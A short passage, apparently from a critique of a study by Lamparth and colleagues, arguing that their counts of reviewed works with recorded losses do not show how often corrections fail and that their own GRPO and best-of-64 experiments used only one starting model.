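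These counts don't measure how often corrections fail. Most of the 25 works without a recorded loss may describe corrections that work, since missing measurements are not evidence of harm. Lamparth and colleagues also judged the other works by their own theory, which most of those works predate. Their own GRPO and best-of-64 experiments don't meet the theory's full standard either, since each used only one starting model.
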